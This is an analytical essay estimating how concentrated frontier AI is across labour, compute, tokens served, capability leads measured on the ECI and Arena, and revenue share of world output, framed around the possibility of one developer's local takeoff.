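Tom Davidson of Forethought considers an extreme case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), in which one company is the first to automate AI research and gains a temporary lead through rapid improvements in its algorithms. It then makes the lead last by buying the vast majority of AI compute, which it can afford because its demonstrations attract more investment and its software gets more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. A company that won a monopoly on frontier AI this way would "ultimately control ~100% of the world's quality-adjusted cognitive labour". That total includes human thinking as well as AI, so the claim is stronger than one about AI labour alone.

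A company's share can approach 100% because it has most of the copies or because its copies are much better than anyone else's, and Davidson's company has both advantages. It owns most of the chips, so it would have most of the labour even if every copy had a weight of one. The claim is weaker for a company that has only the better model, because its rivals would still have their older systems and anyone could run the open ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) put the best freely downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones, a gap comparable to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the invented example, a company with 15% of the copies would need each of them to be worth more than 500 rival copies before its share reached 99%. A four-month lead hardly makes that much difference for most work, though it could if AI systems began to improve much faster.

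A more basic objection is that many tasks gain little from a better model. Epoch AI expects that if compute runs short, prices for the most capable models will rise and everyday users will move to smaller, cheaper ones. Those users may lose little, since Epoch also expects the small models of the near future to match today's best. Suppose that in the invented example 80% of all AI work, measured by value, is of this kind, and that rival copies are useless for the other 20%. The actor then does 15% of the ordinary work and all of the difficult work, which makes 32% of the total, still well short of half.

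This objection is strong as long as the mix of work stays the same. It weakens if much better AI creates valuable work that nobody could do before, such as designing new drugs or machines, because difficult work then makes up more of the total. Davidson's remark is best read as a claim about that later stage. Even then, Davidson does not think the monopolist would automatically dominate the economy, because cognitive labour has to be combined with factories, machines and materials. Davidson considers it unlikely, though "surprisingly plausible", that one company would outgrow the rest of the world.

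### Labour for research and labour for customers

A developer can use its AI copies for its own research or sell their work, and the two uses affect a takeoff differently. A customer who hires a copy to write an advertisement or check a contract chooses the task and keeps the result. Copies that do AI research drive the feedback loop in Yudkowsky's argument, and the developer can keep their findings secret.

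According to Epoch AI, seven million digital workers at OpenAI would be few compared with the world's working population, which is about a hundred times as large or more. But the leading AI developers employed only about 10,000 people between them, and not all of those were researchers. If OpenAI's digital workers could do AI research, they would outnumber those employees 700 to one. A share of total AI labour that looks harmless could therefore still be enough for a local takeoff if one actor devoted all of it to research.

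Control over the labour that developers sell is also less clear. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting those chips would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25%, and at most 50%. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not operate the chips, so it could not simply use them for its own research.

The best evidence on how a developer divides its compute comes from OpenAI, which split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Research and training had taken a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Dean had expected the leader to use a much smaller share of its compute to serve customers, only 30% in 2025, falling to 28% in 2026 and 13% by the end of 2027 as the company kept its best models for its own use. Comparable data on actual use in 2026 are not yet available.

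The leader uses half of its compute for research, but most of that half goes to training models and running experiments. Only a small part supplies AI labour, by running AI systems that do a researcher's job. Dean estimated that part at 3% of all the leader's compute in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

OpenAI's use of its own coding agents gives a rough check. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the agents' work for OpenAI's researchers at the prices outside customers pay. In a chart from OpenAI, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, the median researcher used almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. If 10,000 people each used $600 a day, the total would be $2.2 billion a year, a little over 4% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. This is probably too high for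 August, because 10,000 was Epoch's 2025 estimate of the staff of all the leading developers together, and customers pay more than it costs OpenAI to run the agents. But a few very heavy users could pull the average well above the median. If use kept doubling every month, it would be sixteen times higher by late December.

The rise in late July also suggests that the AI labour OpenAI uses for research may be better than the labour it sells. Willison's best guess is that OpenAI's staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If developers regularly use their newest models internally before selling them, the copies doing their research are better than any that customers or rivals can buy access to. The quality weight should then be higher for research labour than for labour sold, and a measure based on public models would understate the leader's share of research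 labour.

A developer could also move AI labour quickly between serving customers and doing research. If customers use about half of its compute and research agents use about 4%, switching all the customer-serving copies to research would multiply its research labour about twelvefold. The developer would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, so it is more likely to do this briefly near the start of a takeoff than as a lasting policy.

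However, more research labour does not bring proportionally faster progress, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Dean therefore held the compute for running AI researchers at 6% of the leader's total throughout 2027, while raising the compute for their experiments from 14% to 35%. Dean expected that any additional copies would mostly have been waiting for experiments to run. An actor with half of the world's AI research labour but only a tenth of its chips could have the same problem.

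## How concentrated is the AI served to users?

The published figures on AI use don't include a world total, so they can't be used to calculate one company's share. They do suggest an upper limit on that share. Google processed over 3.2 quadrillion (thousand trillion) tokens a month in May 2026, which was probably less than 43% of the world's tokens and perhaps less than a fifth. Shares are easier to find for smaller markets. In one American sample, ChatGPT received half of the prompts sent to seven AI assistants in June 2026.

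### Tokens per month

Google's broadest token count covers all its products, from Search to the Gemini chatbot. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the count at 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Google also reported 980 trillion in July 2025 and over 1.3 quadrillion that October.

A narrower count covers only Google's APIs, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives quarterly figures for the APIs, which rise from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later. The latest figure is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month. In May 2026 the APIs handled about 820 trillion tokens a month, roughly a quarter of Google's total. Much of the rest presumably came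 from Google's own products, such as the AI summaries in its search results, which have over 2.5 billion monthly users.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), on its September 2026 developer conference, gives the company's size as 1.2 billion users. The closest figure to a token count for OpenAI is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 in autumn 2025, which comes to about 570 trillion tokens a month. That estimate counts only the tokens the model wrote, whereas Google counts all the tokens its models process.

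The figure for Microsoft is a minimum. The investor Tunguz reports that over 250 Microsoft customers were each on course to use more than a trillion tokens a year, which adds up to at least about 21 trillion a month. The true total could be many times larger. Pichai (2026) reports in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had nearly 500 customers of that size by July 2026, and the same calculation for Google would give less than a tenth of the tokens its APIs handled over the year.

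China has national totals, but they conflict. Jiang (2026), in *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference*, reports that the country used over 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, more than 1,000 times the figure just over two years earlier. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives over 500 trillion a day as of June but doesn't say who counted them. Chinese use had been slightly more than doubling each quarter, so a 3.6-fold rise in three months would be fast but not absurd. However, the lower total is better established, because the state news agency, Xinhua, has not adopted the higher one. Its *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) still gave 140 trillion in August, and its *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026) mentioned only a scale of 100 trillion in December.

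Some traffic also passes through OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use many developers' models through one account. It handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September 2026, twenty times as many as at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). The seven providers in the title, which come from the cryptocurrency industry, processed about 1% as many tokens a week in October.

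The table converts all these figures to a 30-day month.

| Whose tokens | Date | Tokens a month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion | Company statement |
| Google, APIs only | October 2026 | nearly 1.4 quadrillion | Company statement |
| OpenAI, written by GPT-5 | Autumn 2025 | 570 trillion | Outside estimate |
| Microsoft, largest customers | Early 2026 | at least 21 trillion | Minimum implied by a company projection |
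| China, all companies | March 2026 | over 4.2 quadrillion | National total |
| China, all companies | June 2026 | over 15 quadrillion | National total of unclear origin |
| OpenRouter | September 2026 | 590 trillion | Traffic of one service |
| Seven cryptocurrency-based providers | October 2026 | 7 trillion | Traffic of a small group |

### A ceiling on Google's share

Google's and China's totals hardly overlap, because Google does not offer Gemini in mainland China. Together they came to at least 7.4 quadrillion tokens a month in spring 2026, of which Google had 43%. Google's share of the world total must have been lower, provided that China and Google count tokens in the same way, because the world total also includes OpenAI, Anthropic and every other provider outside China. If China's figure for June is right, Google's share was at most about 18%.

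Estimates of how many tokens the world's chips could produce don't narrow down Google's share. Epoch's range for the newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 comes to between 1.3 and 52 quadrillion tokens a month. Google's 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025 would be anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of that. The range also leaves out Google's own chips, which ran much of its traffic.

### Two samples with different leaders

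Comscore, a company that measures audiences, tracks the prompts Americans send to seven AI assistants. Rijo reports that ChatGPT's share of these prompts fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not publish its panel size or a margin of error, but ChatGPT's 20-point drop is probably too large to be noise.

OpenRouter's traffic gives a very different ranking. According to Xinhua, Chinese models together received more tokens there than American ones for 13 weeks in a row up to 26 July 2026, and the five most used models were all Chinese.

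The two samples cover different people. Comscore's panel consists of Americans who type questions into consumer products. OpenRouter attracts programmers who want to compare models and switch between them, often to save money, while a company with a large contract usually buys from the developer or a cloud provider. OpenRouter's rankings are therefore good evidence of what programmers choose when switching is easy, but poor evidence of which companies serve AI users worldwide. Its mix of customers may also have changed during 2026, since it carried about 7% as many tokens as Google's APIs at the start of the year and roughly half as many by September.

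### Why tokens are a poor unit

The amount of text in a token varies because each developer decides how its models cut text into pieces. If one model cuts a document into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 1,300, the second appears to do 30% more work. Pichai defines tokens as units of data, so Google's totals presumably also include images, sound and video. China has no common standard yet either. Xinhua reports that the authorities there were still working on rules for metering and pricing tokens in December 2026.

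Reading also costs much less than writing, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. Providers also cache text, which means they save the results of reading it in case the same text comes up again. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) points out that a token's price depends on whether it is read or written and whether it is cached. Neon, a Google model, reached 100 trillion tokens 16 days after release, but we can't tell from that total how many of them it wrote.

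Agents inflate token totals the most. As TechNode explains, they repeatedly look things up, reread their context, call other programs and process the results. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, adds 2,000 tokens of new text at each one, and rereads everything so far each time. It will read 2.55 million tokens to process 100,000 tokens of new text. A developer whose customers switch from chatting to running agents could therefore serve 25 times as many tokens without gaining any customers. Many models also write long chains of reasoning that the user never sees, which raises the totals further.

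Finally, counting tokens, like counting copies, treats weak and strong models the same, although a weak model's token may be worth far less. This probably makes Google's share look too large. Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Flash cost less than half as much as comparable models, and that companies using a trillion tokens a day could save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of their work to it, or about $3.40 per million tokens moved. Since October 2026, people with free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, an even smaller model.

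### Who gets the credit for a hosted model?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other developers' models on their own chips and sell access to them. When a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, Anthropic made the model but Amazon runs it, and either company could reasonably count the output as its own.

Epoch AI found that Anthropic and OpenAI record sales differently when another company hosts their models. Anthropic pays for the computing, counts everything the customer spends as revenue, and records the host's cut as an expense. OpenAI did not pay for the computing when Microsoft hosted its models, and until 2026 it recorded only the 20% of revenue that Microsoft passed on. Since OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of this revenue.

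Epoch's compute estimates follow each company's own practice, so they include hosted models for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Epoch estimates that this choice may change the figures by around 10% to 25%. The lower end comes from Anthropic, which reportedly paid its hosts $360 million in 2025. If hosts kept 20% to 40% of each sale, customers spent $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion on hosted Claude models. Epoch estimates roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of all revenue from running Claude. But hosting used only about 10% of Anthropic's compute, because most of its computing budget went to research and training. The upper end comes from the chips Microsoft uses to host OpenAI's models.

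Treating the two developers differently makes Anthropic look closer to OpenAI than it was. By Epoch's published medians, OpenAI had 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. The ratio rises to 1.83 if we include hosted models for both, using the 25% figure for OpenAI, and to about 1.62 if we exclude them for both.

Whether to credit OpenAI with Microsoft's output matters even more for tokens served. OpenAI used only about half of its fleet to serve customers, so if Microsoft's hosting chips equaled 25% of OpenAI's whole fleet, they would equal half of OpenAI's own serving chips. If each produced as many tokens as an OpenAI chip, including them would raise OpenAI's total by up to 50%.

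Whether we should credit AI use to the developer or the host depends on what we want to measure. To measure how many people rely on one developer's models, we should credit the developer, because it trains the model and so largely determines how it behaves, whoever runs it. To measure what an actor could redirect to its own research during a takeoff, we should credit the host, because it controls the chips. Revenue is a bad guide to either. If we assigned credit by revenue, OpenAI would now get none for the models Microsoft hosts, even though OpenAI trained them.

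We have to apply the same rule to every company, whichever rule we choose, or we will count some tokens twice. Google's API figures cover only its own models, so they follow the developer rule and leave out any Claude models it hosts. If we counted Microsoft as a host and OpenAI as a developer, tokens from OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft would appear in both totals. OpenRouter's traffic also overlaps with the totals of the developers it sends requests to.

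The use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to measure because a company that runs one on its own machines doesn't have to tell anyone how much it uses it. Pichai reported over 900 million downloads of Google's open Gemma models by July 2026, and a Chinese official put downloads of Chinese open models at over 10 billion, according to Xinhua. Download counts don't measure how many tokens the models process, since a downloaded copy may serve thousands of people or never run, and automated systems may download the same model repeatedly.

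Leaving out this private use makes every commercial supplier's share look larger than it is. Including it would again require deciding whom to credit with the use. Google has little control over a copy of Gemma once somebody has downloaded it, so a measure of control should credit the use to whoever runs the copy.

### Reach, reliance and use inside the firm

Measuring the AI that a company serves shows how many people the company can influence or inconvenience, which counting its chips does not. A developer with a billion users could change what all of them read by updating one model. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, not far behind OpenAI's 1.2 billion. Nearly 90% of the hundred largest American companies were using Google's AI platform for businesses by July. User numbers can't be converted into shares of a total because many people use more than one assistant.

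A supplier can also reach many users without their relying on it. ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell by 20 percentage points in five months, so many of its users could evidently switch without much trouble. Users would rely more on their supplier if computing power were scarce and rivals had no room for new customers. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, and Pichai said in July that Google could not meet all its demand. A large supplier in such a market can decide which customers to serve.

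The main weakness of this measure for a takeoff is that a developer does not have to serve its best AI to anyone. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 as its strongest model but at first gave it only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. Carbon's share of the tokens served would have been negligible then, however capable it was.

Firms' internal use of AI is already growing fast. Pichai said that Google's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and over three trillion in May. The May figure was still only about 3% of Google's total, so even a sixfold rise would barely change that total. Five more doublings would have made internal use almost as large as Google's total in May. OpenAI's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to TechNews' *奧特曼曝 OpenAI 內部 token 用量冠軍，每月消耗 1,000 億 token* (2026). At that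 rate, one person uses enough in a year to rank among Google's roughly 500 largest cloud customers.

A developer's share of the AI served to users could fall as a local takeoff begins. Suppose a developer serves 30% of the world's tokens, then moves half of its serving chips to research. If its rivals take on the customers it drops, its share falls to 15% while its research speeds up.

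## How many months ahead is the leading developer?

In late November 2026, no developer had a measurable lead in general capability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since early 2024, the top model on the index has typically kept its place for about seven weeks, and as of mid-2026 none had kept it for much longer than three months.

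A developer's lead in months measures the quality of its AI relative to its rivals', rather than the quantity, which shares of chips, copies or tokens measure. There are two ways to calculate it. A trend lead is the gap between two models' scores divided by the rate at which the best score has been rising. If the gap is G points and the best score rises r points a year, the trend lead is 12 × G/r months. Catch-up time is the time between the leader's model reaching a score and a rival's model matching it. Anyone can calculate a trend lead as soon as both scores are public, but measuring catch-up time requires waiting until the rival has caught up.

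### How the index works

Both calculations need a scale that works for several years, and a single benchmark rarely does. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score close to 100%. The ECI gets around this by joining many benchmarks together, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch's methodology gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

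expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal capability, as long as their capability is close to its difficulty.

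Epoch estimates all these numbers at once. Scores for two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared, because other models were tested on both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, the calculation uses no information about time or compute, so any steady rise in the scores comes from the models rather than from an assumption of the method. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A more recent estimate is about 14 points a year since September 2024.

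The ECI is meant to be linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If it isn't, trend leads will be somewhat wrong, but catch-up times won't be, because they depend only on which of two scores is higher.

### The lead that lasted eight days

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gap is a trend lead of 4.3 months. On 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed OpenAI's next model alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. The catch-up time was therefore at most eight days.

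Both figures are correct, but neither measures how far ahead Anthropic's research was. The trend lead means that the best score usually takes about four months to rise by five points. It compares Anthropic's newest model with one that OpenAI was about to replace. OpenAI could not have trained and tested a new model in eight days, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been almost finished when Fable 5.2 came out. The catch-up time mostly reflects when the two companies chose to release their models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could copy a breakthrough in a week. A small change in either schedule could have put OpenAI first.

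Staggered releases can produce apparent leads between equally capable developers. Suppose two developers are always equally capable and improve by 14 points a year. Each releases a model every four months, and their releases alternate, so a new model appears every two months. Each new model beats the other developer's latest by 2.3 points, which is a trend lead of two months. In the published scores, the lead would switch between the developers every two months, or six times a year.

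A trend lead also depends on which trend is used. At the pre-2024 rate of 8 points a year, Fable 5.2's five points would have been a lead of seven and a half months. Epoch AI noted that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for reasoning models. If progress has sped up, five points now correspond to less than four months, though Epoch warned that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do a job its rivals cannot. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none of them, including the two that top the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

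### How long past leads lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the longest lead on record. Epoch AI found that it topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and that the lead changed hands 17 times between then and mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the best score rises by about two points in that time.

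The Decoder offers two explanations for GPT-4's long lead: it was an outlier when it appeared, and competition has become much fiercer since. Slower improvement in scores at the time also contributed. A model 8 points ahead of its rivals would keep its lead for about a year if they improved by 8 points a year, but only about seven months if they improved by 14.

The seven-week median is for individual models, and a developer can stay on top for longer by releasing a model that beats its own previous one. In the scores that Epoch AI published in spring 2026, GPT-5 led from 7 August 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. OpenAI retook the lead with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December and extended it with GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then led for two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. The top model changed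 six times in these 259 days, but OpenAI had the top score on 222 of them.

OpenAI held first place for a long time without pulling far ahead. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, GPT-5.2 Pro 154.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex 155.9. Each score was less than two points above the previous one, so Google was never more than a few months behind.

### How far behind the others are

Open-weight models limit how far ahead a developer can get, because everyone else can use them. Their average lag in 2026 is four months, slightly more than the three months that Epoch AI found for January 2023 to October 2025.

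Epoch calculated the 2026 average by taking the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it found the last date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that model. To test significance, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. It counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

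The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, that is a lead of nearly seven months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make a similar advance, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. So the same gap can reasonably count as four, six, seven or eight and a half months.

The trend lead can change much faster than the lag in calendar time. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had been the first model to pass that score, five months earlier, so Kimi's calendar lag was five months. GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model on 20 April, had a trend lead of 5.3 months over Kimi. Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record to 159.4. This increased the trend lead to 6.6 months, although Kimi's calendar lag had grown by only three days.

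The true lag of open models is probably longer than four months. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. The lag also varies by field. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, many of which are open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

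The same conversion works for individual developers. The table uses a rate of 15 points a year and covers spring 2024 to February 2026. It shows each developer's distance from the trend line of the best scores, so a negative number means a model was ahead of the trend.

| Developer | Smallest lag, months | Largest lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
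| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

A developer's lag grows by one month for every month in which it releases nothing better, then drops on the day it releases a better model. Anthropic's lag was at its largest, seven months, just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and at its smallest, about one month, just after. A lag of a few months may therefore show only how recently a developer last released a model.

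Meta's lag of nearly 20 months is too long for the release calendar alone to explain. A lack of chips doesn't explain it either, since Meta had nearly as much AI compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1. The record had first passed that level on 5 February, so Meta was now only about two months behind. A long lag among the leading developers evidently need not be permanent, at least for a developer that has the resources to start again.

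### How far to trust a gap of a few points

The uncertainty in a single score is often larger than the gap between leading models. In Epoch's scores from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had a 90% interval of 155.8 to 167.5, which is as wide as ten months of progress at 14 points a year. Anthropic's best score at the time, 156.2 for Claude Opus 4.7, fell within that interval.

As with the estimates of chip ownership, overlapping intervals make the ranking look less certain than it is, because a change in the estimated difficulty of a hard benchmark, for example, affects every model that took it. In November 2026, Epoch adopted a statistical method that estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Epoch put this probability at 99% for GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.1, which had scored about three points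 less, but at only 72% for Astra against Claude Opus 5.5, which had shared first place with it in October. By this method, a lead of two or three months can be nearly certain, while a lead of a few weeks may be little better than a guess.

Scores also change after release as new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 points in an early estimate to 169 by November, which is equivalent to two and a half months of progress and more than half of Fable 5.2's lead. But Fable 5.1's score also rose over roughly the same period, from 164 to 166, so the gap between it and Astra changed less than either score.

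The probabilities allow for noise in the benchmark results, but they assume the method is right. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies one weakness in the method. The formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch treats a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a model needs to be about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty to reach 99.9%, but only 22 points above it to reach 99%. Treating a perfect score as 99% instead could therefore lower the ability it implies by about 11 points, although results on harder benchmarks reduce the effect on the final estimate.

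Saturation makes a benchmark less precise well before a model reaches 100%. *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a deliberately simple model of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50% on the most difficult tier determines an AI model's ECI to within 0.75 points, or about three weeks of progress, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points, or more than three months. The loss of precision is greatest for the leading model because it has the fewest hard tests left.

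A single scale also hides differences in what developers are good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but it was three points behind in software engineering. Its trend lead was a little under two months overall, but it was two and a half months behind in software engineering, the field closest to AI research. The software score is arguably more relevant to a takeoff driven by AI that improves AI. Which company leads the general index depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes.

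Developers can also influence the scores. Some results come from their own reports, which may include only the tests on which their models did well. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, but it cannot prevent developers from training their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

Finally, release dates depend on developers' decisions as well as their ability. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners first, much as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon. The leads in this section are based only on models that developers have released and outsiders have tested.

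### Do other yardsticks give the same lead?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their capability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of this horizon. If that relationship still held, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra meant its time horizon was about twice as long.

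This is a translation of the ECI lead and doesn't independently confirm it. Both measures show that progress sped up in 2024, with METR's horizon growing about 40% faster from that October. But both rely on tests chosen with current models in mind, so they may share some errors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, which makes METR's tests less useful for measuring a gap of a few months.

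The Arena leaderboard is a more independent check because its ratings come from people who compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists Anthropic's best model at 1,503 points in March 2026, followed by xAI's at 1,495, Google's at 1,494 and OpenAI's at 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic's model and OpenAI's means voters would prefer Anthropic's about 53% of the time.

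Arena points convert to months in the same way as ECI points. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 90 points a year. The table compares the resulting lags with ECI lags, calculated at 14 points a year, for five developers with scores on both.

| Developer | Best ECI score by mid-March 2026 | Months behind on the ECI | Arena rating, March 2026 | Months behind on Arena |
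|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 157.7 | 0 | 1,481 | 2.9 |
| Google | 156.6 | 0.9 | 1,494 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 155.3 | 2.1 | 1,503 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 146.5 | 9.7 | 1,424 | 10.5 |
| Alibaba | 146.1 | 10.0 | 1,449 | 7.2 |

The two measures rank the three American developers in opposite order, so which one led depends on the measure. On both, the three were within about three months of each other, and the two Chinese developers were seven to ten months behind. Meta's Arena rating of 1,335 put it about 22 months behind, close to its ECI lag of 19.5 months in February. Benchmark scores and human votes have very different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that the large gaps were real.

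Arena's ratings also have problems. Voters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Singh and colleagues, in an analysis cited by Stanford HAI, argue that developers gain an advantage if they can test or swap versions of a model without a public record. They also found that training on more Arena-style data improves performance on tests drawn from Arena, so a high rating may partly reflect such training.

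More recent rankings also differ on which model comes first. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra, the reverse of their order on the ECI, and placed Meta third among developers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Fable 5.2, but did badly at software engineering.

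## What share of world economic output does one AI developer produce?

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading independent AI developers, each had revenue below 0.1% of gross world product. Anthropic's revenue was running at 0.07% to 0.08%. Its share of world output was smaller, because a firm's output excludes what it buys from suppliers.

### Revenue against world output

Anthropic's accounts became public when it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, gives its revenue for the third quarter as $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier. Four such quarters would bring in $67.8 billion. Gross world product is a little over $100 trillion, judging by Epoch AI's remark that nearly $1 trillion of AI investment would be almost 1% of it. The share is therefore:

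$67.8 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.068%

If world output were $120 trillion, the share would be 0.057%, so the exact total hardly matters here.

Anthropic also publishes a run rate, which was $81 billion on 31 October. To calculate it, the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times a month's subscription fees. The run rate is more up to date than the quarterly figure, but one busy month can inflate it.

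OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. News outlets had put it at $70 billion in September. Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, which counts sales through cloud companies in full.

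| Developer and figure | Annual rate | Share of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 × 4 | $5.5 billion | 0.006% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $67.8 billion | 0.068% |
| Anthropic, run rate in October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.081% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $40 billion | 0.040% |
| OpenAI, annualised, November 2026 | $50 billion | 0.050% |
| OpenAI, annualised, September 2026, by Anthropic's method | $70 billion | 0.070% |

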